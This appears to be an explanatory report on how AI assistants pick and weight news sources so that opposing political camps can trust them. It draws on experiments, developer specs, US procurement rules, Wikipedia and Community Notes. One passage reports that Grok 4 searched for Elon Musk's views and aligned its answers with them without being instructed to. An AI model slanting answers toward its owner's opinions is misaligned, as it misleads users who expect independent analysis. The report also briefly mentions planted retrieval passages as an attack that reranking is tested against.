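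Adding references significantly raised trust, and including an invalid one did not lower it. In seven of the nine queries, the researchers replaced only one reference with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. They changed nothing in the other two, because Google's original references were already partly invented. The experiment therefore shows that people don't notice one bad reference among several, but not that they will accept any list of links.

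*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. If all the citations in those answers were random, people could have spotted the mismatch more easily. One citation raised trust about as much as five.

References had less effect on the most divisive questions. Li and Aral found that they significantly increased trust on questions about civilian oversight of the police, jobs lost to AI, and inflation, but not on questions about gun control, immigration, taxes on the wealthy, or universal healthcare. People who already have an opinion on gun control may not trust an answer more because it includes links. The effect could also have been too small to detect in a single query.

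Republicans trusted AI-generated results more than Democrats did, as people on the right did in Britain. References raised Democrats' trust more than Republicans'. Only 24% of the sample leaned Republican, while 58% leaned Democratic. That left about 190 Republicans in each of the groups that did and did not see references, so the difference between the parties needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

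Showing readers how well statements are supported can also reduce trust. The researchers used orange to highlight statements for which they had found conflicting evidence online, and green for statements with valid references. People trusted the highlighted text less than the same text without highlighting, even when both colours appeared. A developer who tested designs only by how much people trusted them would keep the links, valid or not, and drop the highlighting.

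A calculation shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a user accepts 60% of its answers without being able to tell which are right. The user accepts 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are right. If decorative links raise acceptance to 80%, the user accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and the share that is right is still 80%. If the assistant instead puts warnings on half of its wrong answers, and the user rejects those but still accepts 60% of the rest, the user accepts 48 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Overall acceptance falls to 54%, but the share of accepted answers that are right rises to 89%.

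Li and Aral asked about trust in each answer as a whole, so their results can't show whether the highlighting made people doubt the right statements. Testing that would require recording how often members of each party accept correct claims and how often they accept incorrect ones. Democrats and Republicans would both trust an assistant that told them what they already believed, but this test would show that the two groups were accepting different falsehoods.

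## Rules that developers and governments have written

Developers write documents describing how they want their models to behave, and governments have begun to set written conditions for the models they buy. Most of these documents call for accuracy and political balance, but few explain how to decide which source to believe. Wikipedia's editors have been working on that problem for much longer than developers or governments have.

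### Developers' instructions on sources

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, has the clearest rule on official sources of any developer document. It says Claude should match its confidence to the evidence, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Under these rules, no official body is a full epistemic authority, because better evidence can always outweigh its statements.

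That freedom helps only if the model can weigh evidence well. Models that were compared with systematic reviews trusted low-quality findings too readily. A model that does this could reject a sound official position because of a few poor papers.

The constitution is vaguer about websites. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be sceptical of "low-quality or unreliable" ones but does not define these terms. Anthropic also says it might write more specific guidelines on how to weight search results, and that it may not publish all its guidelines widely. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows changes to Claude's standing instructions, concluded that Anthropic leaves the guidelines on web search and citation, among other parts, out of the published version. He based this partly on Claude's own description of its instructions.

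Anthropic wants Claude to be fair and trustworthy on political topics, and wants people of all political views to see it that way. By default, Claude should use neutral terms and try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But a model will probably judge whether a consensus exists from academic and journalistic sources whose balance is in dispute. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults.

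OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. It centers on a chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply when the company, a developer and a user want different things. Under the rule "Assume an objective point of view" in the February 2025 version, the model should describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and avoid giving fringe views undue emphasis. The rule doesn't list reliable outlets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it as a user-level default, which means a user can override it.

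xAI's instructions for Grok were more specific about the media, and they changed several times in 2025. In the spring, xAI warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, Fortune (2025) reported. In early July it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". On 11 July it added an instruction to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and four days later it restored an earlier prompt, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

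Giving opinion less weight is sensible, but the early July instruction makes no distinction between a Reuters analysis and an Infowars monologue. Grok's answers changed that week. On 8 July it said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and by 11 July it said there were two. Several instructions had changed at once, so the one about the media may not have caused the change.

The Decoder reported that Grok 4's instructions called for a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. On the minimum wage question, that would include both the restaurant lobby and the union, but it wouldn't help Grok choose between them or decide how much weight to give the labour office, which is supposed to represent neither side.

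Written instructions are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Grok 4 searched for the views of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, on immigration and abortion before answering, although nothing in its prompt told it to. xAI explained that when users asked what Grok thought, the model looked for what Musk or the company had said so that its answer would match. Willison recorded that the company then added a line requiring responses to come from Grok's "independent" analysis. In the audit of the 2026 Senate races, Grok cited the *New York Times* more than any other outlet, despite the earlier warnings about mainstream media.

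### Tests of political even-handedness

Developers' published tests measure the slant of answers rather than the choice of sources. For a test it published in October 2025, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political rhetoric
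- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to engage without good reason

OpenAI excluded web search from this test because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. An assistant could therefore do well on the test and still cite only one side's newspapers when it searched the web.

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an argument for the Democratic approach to healthcare, and the other for the Republican approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two answers for depth and quality, and checked whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model had refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

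These criteria don't cover sources either. A model could get full marks for two equally good essays that take every fact from the same left-leaning newspaper. The test also rewards equal treatment even when one party's position on a factual question is much better supported, in which case an honest pair of essays may differ in quality.

Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 99% on Anthropic's even-handedness test in October 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is machine-run, found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that score. It ran its own test with 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm a score as high as 99%,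 because a model that was even-handed 92% of the time would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty.

Requests for partisan essays may also be a poor sample of what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations in the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. More often, they asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue. For those questions, finding an accurate and current source matters more than arguing both sides equally well.

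### American rules for government AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The White House budget director, Vought (2025), explained how to apply them in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

- **Truth-seeking:** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
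- **Ideological neutrality:** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order, which gave diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as its example of a dogma. Vought's restatement of the principle omits the example. The memo doesn't define "reliable information", so a vendor still has to decide whether a university, a newspaper or an agency counts as reliable.

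The memo is more precise about disclosure. Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. For riskier uses, they can also request the results of bias tests, the standing instructions that govern how a model responds when reliable information is contradictory, and other information. That request would cover instructions like Grok's on the media and might cover Claude's unpublished guidelines on search, although the vendor would disclose them only to the agency. Agencies can also ask about features that make a model cite its sources, which would help users check an answer but wouldn't determine which sources the model chose.

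Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

Agencies have turned the two principles into different contract terms. The order prohibits *intentional* partisan judgments, but the contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) bars a model, by default, from systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". That covers unintended bias, such as bias a model absorbs from its training text. It also conflicts with the department's demand for accuracy, because accurate answers disadvantage any viewpoint that depends on a false claim.

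The department requires vendors to test for bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible, and can withhold payment from those that fail to fix a violation. Its clause also mentions "curated data sources" as one way to keep answers factual but doesn't specify who should curate them, a sensitive choice after the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of NewsGuard. The clause doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, which cover most of the department's national laboratories.

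The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, chose weaker wording. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the agency's draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

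However, the government kept considerable power. It can test a model for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting company policies, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. These powers give vendors a reason to avoid answers the current administration dislikes, even accurate ones. A model that passed one administration's tests might not seem neutral to supporters of the other party, since trust in government changes with the presidency.

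A day after the GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon issued templates for its own contracts and told its purchasing officials that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. Harper reports that officials can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

European law focuses more on training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, includes a list of the web domains from which the provider collected the most text. This list could help researchers investigate where a model's preference for certain sources came from. The act does not require a model's answers to be politically balanced. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate political content by requiring services to uphold "core socialist values".

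### Wikipedia's ratings and Grokipedia's sources

Wikipedia has the most developed written system for choosing sources. Under its guideline, editors favour published sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy, and judge reliability in context. A source doesn't have to be neutral, so a newspaper with a strong conservative or liberal slant can qualify if its reporting is accurate. Media Bias/Fact Check, by contrast, combines bias and accuracy in one credibility score.

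Editors of the English Wikipedia keep a list of outlets whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They can rate an outlet as generally reliable, generally unreliable, or somewhere in between. They can also "deprecate" it, which generally prohibits its use except in a few cases, such as for statements about itself. Ratings can differ by subject. Fox News, for example, has a lower rating for politics and science than for its other reporting.

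To downgrade an outlet, a Wikipedia editor starts a discussion on a public noticeboard, ideally with examples of errors. For a major change, editors hold a formal request for comment. An editor who took no part then judges the outcome by the strength of the arguments under Wikipedia's policies, rather than by counting votes. Editors deprecated the *Daily Mail* this way in 2017, citing poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. Anyone can read the discussion and later challenge the result, which isn't possible with a preference a model learned in training.

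Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza analysed citations across English Wikipedia and found a moderate but systematic preference for liberal news outlets, which differences in the outlets' factual reliability did not explain. This is evidence against the simplest defence of the list, that editors merely choose the more accurate outlets, although it depends on the reliability ratings Yang and Colavizza used.

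Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and is now one of its best-known critics, wants to abolish what he calls its source blacklists. He argues that they exclude conservative outlets and so make articles one-sided. Defenders reply that editors judge outlets by their record and have also deprecated left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats. A few such cases can't show that editors apply the same standard to both sides. Editors also choose which outlets to discuss, so a right-leaning outlet could face more scrutiny than an equally inaccurate left-leaning one.

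These disputes affect assistants because models often cite Wikipedia. A model that relies on a Wikipedia article also relies on the editors' choice of sources, even if it has no rule of its own about them.

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, uses Grok to write and check articles in place of volunteer editors. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared nearly all of it with Wikipedia soon after the launch. Much of the text closely followed Wikipedia's, but Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable or have blacklisted, with dozens of citations to Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia's than other articles did.

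Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with ratings from outside researchers, so their finding does not depend solely on judging Grokipedia by the ratings of its rival, Wikipedia, which would be circular. The broader increase in low-quality sources is stronger evidence than the most shocking examples, because dozens of citations are a tiny share of a site with hundreds of thousands of articles, and an article about Infowars might reasonably cite Infowars. The increase suggests that dropping Wikipedia's list without an effective replacement can let in poor sources along with any that the list had unfairly excluded.

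### One dispute under each set of rules

The early debate about how COVID-19 spreads shows how the rules differ. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public that the disease was not airborne. By July, 239 scientists had signed a letter arguing that studies pointed to infection through the air, and the WHO was beginning to acknowledge the possibility. It later accepted that the virus spreads this way. The table shows how each set of rules would probably have applied if someone had asked an assistant in early July 2020 whether COVID-19 was airborne. All of the rules except Wikipedia's were written after that date.

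| Rules | Probable answer |
|---|---|
| Model Spec, February 2025 | Describe both positions, with space in proportion to the evidence and the reliable sources behind each |
| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Estimate the probability from the studies, even if the result contradicts the WHO |
| Grok 4's instructions, July 2025 | Search for sources on every side, discount media opinion, and reach an independent conclusion |
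| US federal principles, 2025 | Give the evidence and acknowledge that reliable information is contradictory |
| Wikipedia's medical guideline | Rely mainly on the WHO and reviews of the research, and give little weight to individual new studies |

An assistant following Claude's rule could have reached the right answer first, and one following Wikipedia's guideline would probably have reached it last. But the same spring, a small French study without random assignment suggested that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine helped COVID-19 patients, and large randomised trials later found no benefit. Wikipedia's guideline would have led an assistant to wait for stronger evidence. Claude's rule would have worked only if the model had recognised how weak the study was.

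The better rule therefore depends on how accurately the model judges such disputes. If the official body is right in 70% of them, an assistant that always follows it will be right equally often. An assistant that judges for itself will do better only if it is right more than 70% of the time, and Anthropic's even-handedness test doesn't measure how often the model is right.

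## Design proposals for assistants trusted by opposing camps

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably believe one expert over another when the two disagree and the layperson can't judge the subject directly. A juror listening to rival forensic witnesses has this problem, and so does an assistant that has retrieved two economists' opposite conclusions about a wage law.

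### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

1. the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other
2. agreement from other experts
3. third parties' appraisals of the experts, including their qualifications
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

An assistant can read both economists' papers in full, which few jurors would do. Even a layperson who can't follow the technical points can notice when one expert has answered every objection and the other hasn't, which Goldman counts as indirect evidence of expertise. But he warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too. Models also have trouble judging the content of arguments, as the comparison with systematic reviews showed.

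Agreement is useful only if the second expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. When expert X asserts a claim and expert Y then agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees | X asserts it, and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts it, and it is false)

If Y repeats 80% of X's claims whether they are true or false, the ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and Y adds no evidence even though Y doesn't copy everything. If Y checks X's reasoning first, then repeats 80% of the true claims but only 20% of the false ones, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so Y adds evidence despite relying partly on X. Goldman applies this to evolution. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a layperson to side with the creationists, because he assumes they depend more on the leaders of their movement.

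An assistant can look for copying by comparing the wording, dates and links of the pages it retrieves, but it can't easily detect that two researchers had the same teacher or avoid the same taboo topic.

An expert's qualifications are easy to look up, but people in the same field grant them and may share its errors. Information about an expert's interests is often available too. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have mainly sponsored studies of drugs they expected to do well, which would explain some of the gap. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to find, because every other expert the assistant might consult in that field has it too.

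Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson may be unable to judge an expert's answer when it is given, but many answers become easy to check later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A developer could compile thousands of past predictions before an assistant answers its first question, whereas a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up a witness's.

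### Approved lists and the NewsGuard dispute

The simplest design restricts an assistant to outlets that someone has already approved. NewsGuard sells a chatbot that draws on its database of 12,000 publishers that its analysts consider reliable, and the company will share revenue with the publishers the chatbot cites, the Pew Research Center reports. The revenue sharing gives publishers a financial reason to stay on the list.

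A list of approved outlets works well against planted pages and impersonation if it identifies outlets by web address rather than by name. It would have kept out the video that led Meta AI to attribute a false story to *Le Point*. But NewsGuard overpromises when it says that no hoaxes from Russian or Chinese disinformation networks will "infect its answers", since reliable outlets sometimes repeat false stories. A list also doesn't help when two approved outlets disagree, and it would exclude the blogger whose document shows that the labour office left out a county.

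The larger difficulty is getting users to trust whoever compiles the list, as NewsGuard's dispute with the US government shows. In late 2024, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel", and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. With Ferguson as chair, the FTC demanded records going back to 2018, and NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before asking the agency to withdraw the demand.

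The FTC dropped the demand in April 2026, but its settlements with advertising agencies still affect NewsGuard's business. The agencies may not direct clients' money according to judgments of an outlet's accuracy or journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks. The FTC says the agencies had colluded, cutting off revenue to "disfavored political viewpoints". MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports that a federal judge in NewsGuard's lawsuit refused to block the FTC's actions because the company had not shown irreparable harm, and that NewsGuard asked an appeals court to reverse that decision.

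In MediaPost's *FTC: Dentsu, Publicis, WPP To Discontinue 'Brand Safety' Standards*, Gordon Crovitz, who runs NewsGuard with Steven Brill, blames lobbying by Newsmax, a conservative channel that NewsGuard scores well below Fox News. The gap between the two channels' scores is evidence that NewsGuard doesn't rate by politics alone, though it could still be marking both too low. None of these settlements covers AI companies, but an assistant that relied on one company's list would lose the trust of people who consider that company biased, even if every rating were fair.

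### Reliability estimates in retrieval

A system can give each source a weight instead of accepting or rejecting whole outlets. For independent sources that are right with probability *p* on a yes-or-no question, the correct weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The labour office, which is right 90% of the time, gets 2.20, and a blog that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The system adds the weights on each side, so it again takes six such blogs (2.43) to outweigh the office.

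*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) described an early system of this kind. The system estimates each source's reliability, retrieves documents source by source instead of from one pool, and combines their answers by a weighted vote. The paper reports that the estimates worked and that the system performed well with sources of mixed quality.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses reliability earlier, multiplying it by relevance to decide which documents the model reads. A page with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.4 scores 0.36, so it ranks below a page with a relevance of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8, which scores 0.48. The paper tests this against planted passages written to look relevant. The same multiplication could also rank the blogger's document too low for the model to read it. Weighting sources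 after the model has read them avoids that, but leaves the model more exposed to planted text.

Both systems are designed for accuracy, so their results can't show whether people of opposed politics would trust the answers. Trust depends partly on where the reliability estimates come from. Estimates from a ratings company bring in the dispute over that company, and estimates based on agreement among sources reward sources that copy each other.

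Goldman's argument suggests scoring outlets on claims that were uncertain when published and became easy to check afterwards, such as forecasts, reports of how a court would rule, and early vote counts. Outlets with few checked claims need an adjustment because their scores rest on less evidence. One method adds ten imaginary claims to every outlet's record, eight of them correct, to represent a typical outlet. A small newspaper that got 9 of 10 claims right then drops from 90% to 85% (17 of 20), while a large one that got 850 of 1,000 right stays at about 85%.

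However, checkable claims may not resemble the disputed ones. An outlet could report thousands of football results correctly and still misreport immigration. It could even publish easy facts to build a good record.

Separate records for each field and type of claim would prevent this. An outlet would have one record for crime counts and another for explanations of why crime rose. This would require a lot of checking. With 20 fields and two types of claim, each outlet would have 40 records. Telling 90% accuracy from 85% takes roughly 700 claims per record, so each outlet would need about 28,000 checked claims. Pooling similar fields would reduce the number. Someone also has to decide which field a question belongs to. Whether schools should have closed in a pandemic is partly a question for epidemiologists and partly one for education researchers, and the choice could determine the answer.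 Claims about values have no track record, so this method can't give them a weight.

### Equal space, disclosure and user choice

Giving each side equal space requires no ratings. It also makes answers seem fairer, since people saw less slant in models that researchers had told to be neutral. But each side gets half the answer whatever the evidence, so a group could gain space just by denying something well established. The developer also has to decide who counts as a side. A debate about immigration can include unions, employers, churches and libertarians, who don't divide into two sides.

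Another approach is to tell users more about the sources a model cites without changing how it chooses them. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show its scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. If ChatGPT cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, the user sees a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning to proceed with "maximum caution". OpenAI and Google don't display the scores, so only people who have the extension, which costs $4.95 a month, can see them. The scores also appear only after the model has chosen its sources. The announcement gives no evidence that people who see the scores believe fewer false claims.

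People seem to need help, since only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots told the Pew Research Center that they find it easy to determine what is true. A note that a report comes "from the restaurant industry's lobby" would be harder to dispute than a score or a leaning label, because anyone can verify who published the report. But readers may use the note as a reason to ignore a report that is right. In the wage example, both the lobby and the union have an interest in the answer, so disclosure alone can't settle which to believe.

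Users could also choose their own sources, or choose whose ratings the assistant applies. Similarly, the FTC's settlements still let an advertiser ask its agency to use ratings. This design would probably win the most trust because people would pick sources they already trust, but that could also leave two users with different numbers for the same payroll count. An assistant could reduce this problem by also answering from its default sources and pointing out where the two answers differ. A user who chose only union publications would then learn that the labour office reports a different number.

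### Ranking by agreement across camps

Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users also rate one another's notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Researchers call this *bridging*. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who all worked at Twitter, describe the model behind it:

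Predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the overall mean, or how favourable ratings are in general.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater term, or how generous rater *u* is.
- *i*ₙ is the note term, or how helpful people find note *n* apart from their viewpoints.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

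The program estimates all of these numbers from the ratings, without data on anyone's party. It displays a note if the note term is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if the term is −0.08 or below. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same thresholds, though X has since added more rules.

Suppose 90 raters are on the left (position −1) and 10 are on the right (position +1), all equally generous. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, and the overall mean is 0.3. With these positions, the note term is the midpoint of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.3.

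| Note | Left's average | Right's average | Average of all 100 | Note term | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | No |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.45 | Yes |

Birdwatch's earlier rule required 84% of ratings to be favourable, so it would have displayed A and rejected B. The new model does the opposite, even though the left has nine times as many raters as the right.

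If nobody on the right rates a note, the ratings alone can't show whether it is helpful or merely popular with the left. The model penalizes large values, and the penalty on note terms is five times as large as the penalty on positions, so it attributes one-sided praise mostly to position. A note that 100 left-wing raters all found helpful, and that nobody else rated, would get a note term of only about 0.12.

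The same method could score sources if people rated how well outlets handled particular stories, with a source term replacing the note term. Pew's figures on trust in PBS give a rough illustration. If trust counts as 1, distrust as 0 and everything else as 0.5, Democrats average about 0.78 and Republicans about 0.49. With the same overall mean of 0.3, PBS would get a source term of 0.33, just below the threshold. Rating single stories would be better than rating whole outlets, because a person can assess a story without relying on the outlet's reputation, especially if the name is hidden.

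Bridging has better evidence of cross-party appeal than the other proposals. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 15,935 Twitter users, showing some of them misleading posts with notes and others the same posts without notes. Notes the bridging model selected made people about 26% less likely to agree with a post's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful. In an earlier survey, switching from the 84% rule to the bridging model raised perceived helpfulness by about 3 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Later research found that people across the political spectrum generally trust community notes more than fact-checkers' labels, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026).

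Wojcik and colleagues call the selected notes "objectively informative", but they measured only whether notes changed people's minds. A false note that persuaded its readers would also have counted as a success.

### What agreement misses

Bridging depends on what people find helpful, so a falsehood that both camps believe can pass. In the example above, a false note that each side rates at 0.8 gets a note term of 0.50 and appears, while an accurate note that the left rates at 0.9 and the right at 0.3 gets 0.30 and stays hidden.

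*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used a language model to check notes on health claims that people had rated helpful, and about 14% failed on correctness. Two human experts then examined 89 relevant but incorrect notes. Some made claims that their cited sources didn't support, others distorted their sources, and the rest overgeneralized. The raters had apparently accepted a citation as proof without comparing the source with the note.

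X had published only 10.85% of the 2.3 million notes analysed in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams, but 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Of the posts Grok judged false, 25.4% had a note disputing them, and X was displaying such a note on 27.5% of these, so about 7% of the posts judged false carried a visible correction. Grok's verdicts can be wrong, but not often enough to explain such low coverage.

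*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that posts get about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it takes about 48. An assistant has to answer within seconds, so it could use source scores calculated in advance, but it couldn't wait for a balanced crowd to judge a story published that morning.

A single left-right scale also hides some disagreements. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two scales and found that it predicted unseen ratings better than with one. A third scale added little. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of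 the unpublished notes may have been worse, and the researchers say adding a second scale would not by itself get them published. The finding still matters for assistants because a panel balanced between Democrats and Republicans could consist entirely of people who trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Rewarding agreement can also change how people rate. In September 2022, Birdwatch began basing users' right to write notes on how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Elon Musk bought Twitter a month later, so the new rule may not be the only cause. But users who had experienced the change shifted more than newcomers did, which suggests some people had learned to give the expected answer.

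Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. Their method subtracts the rating the model predicts, given a person's usual generosity and viewpoint, from the person's actual rating, and measures how much the difference varies. The weight is 1 divided by that variance, so a rater with a variance of 0.04 counts four times as much as one with 0.16. People can disagree with the majority every time and keep their influence. The method predicted new ratings better than X's did. However, someone can be consistently wrong, so the facts still need checking.

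### Two questions under each proposal

The proposals differ more on some questions than on others. The table compares them on whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, where the evidence is very strong, and on whether a state should raise its minimum wage, which involves both facts and values.

| Proposal | Cause of warming | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Correct, but easy to dismiss for anyone who distrusts the list | Good employment figures, with no way to settle the value question |
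| Track records by field | Correct and confident, because past temperature forecasts are now checkable | Strong on job counts, weaker on causes, silent on values |
| Equal space | Misleading, because it makes a settled question look open | Fair on values, but may treat a weak study like a strong one |
| Disclosure | Depends on the model's choice of sources | Useful, since the lobby and the union both have an interest |
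| User-chosen sources | May be wrong for users who choose badly | May hide the costs or benefits that a user's side ignores |
| Agreement across camps | May leave out the correct answer if one camp rejects it | Good at finding facts and wording that both sides accept |

Giving both sides equal space works worst on warming and fairly well on the minimum wage, while relying on sources' track records does the reverse. An assistant therefore shouldn't use one method for a whole answer. For the wage question, it could first estimate the effects on jobs and pay from sources with good records on such estimates, and state the uncertainty. It could then explain, giving both views equal space, that people who accept the same estimates may still disagree because some care more about higher pay for those who keep their jobs and others care more about those who can't find work.

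Agreement across camps would be most useful as the last step. Some accurate explanations of warming will sound less partisan than others. A developer could first discard the inaccurate explanations, then have people from both camps rate the rest and use the one with the highest note term. If the raters went first, they might discard the accurate explanations before anyone had checked them.

### A test suite

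No single test can show that an assistant deserves trust from both camps, so the five tests below cover different failures. People from both parties should agree on the test items in advance. The tests should run with web search on, unlike OpenAI's test of political slant.

The first proposal is a test that swaps source labels. Researchers would choose claims that the model considers equally likely to be true or false, then attribute them to left-leaning and right-leaning outlets whose checked claims have been equally accurate. If an outlet's name raises the model's confidence in a claim from 50% to 97%, the model is treating that outlet as right 97% of the time. If the outlet's real record is 90%, the model trusts it too much. A gap in average trust between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equal records would be political bias. To measure these differences, the researchers would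 need to record the model's confidence as well as its choices.

The second test would use matched claims, half welcome to the left and half to the right. Each half would contain equal numbers of true and false claims, all of which people with no stake in the answers had found equally difficult. An assistant could show a double standard by accepting more of the false claims one side welcomes or by rejecting more of the true ones, so the test would need to count both kinds of error.

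In the third test, experts would endorse right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others. The assistant should gain more from the right endorsements than it loses from the wrong ones, given how often such experts are right. Some questions would come with a passage that contains the answer, and on these an expert's opinion should make almost no difference. Others would fall outside the expert's field, such as a question about tax law when the expert is a physicist.

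The fourth would show the assistant a report alone, then with three copies from different outlets, and then with three separate investigations that reached the same conclusion. The assistant's confidence should stay the same for the copies and rise for the investigations. It also shouldn't fall when a note reveals the copying, which happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The last would use outcomes that nobody knows yet, such as next month's employment figures or the ruling in a pending case. The assistant would give a probability for each, and researchers would score it by the squared difference from the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The model can't have memorised these answers, and an employment count involves no fact-checker for either party to accuse of bias,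 though either might still distrust the agency that publishes it. Comparing the scores for outcomes that please Democrats with those that please Republicans would show whether the assistant's forecasts favour one side.
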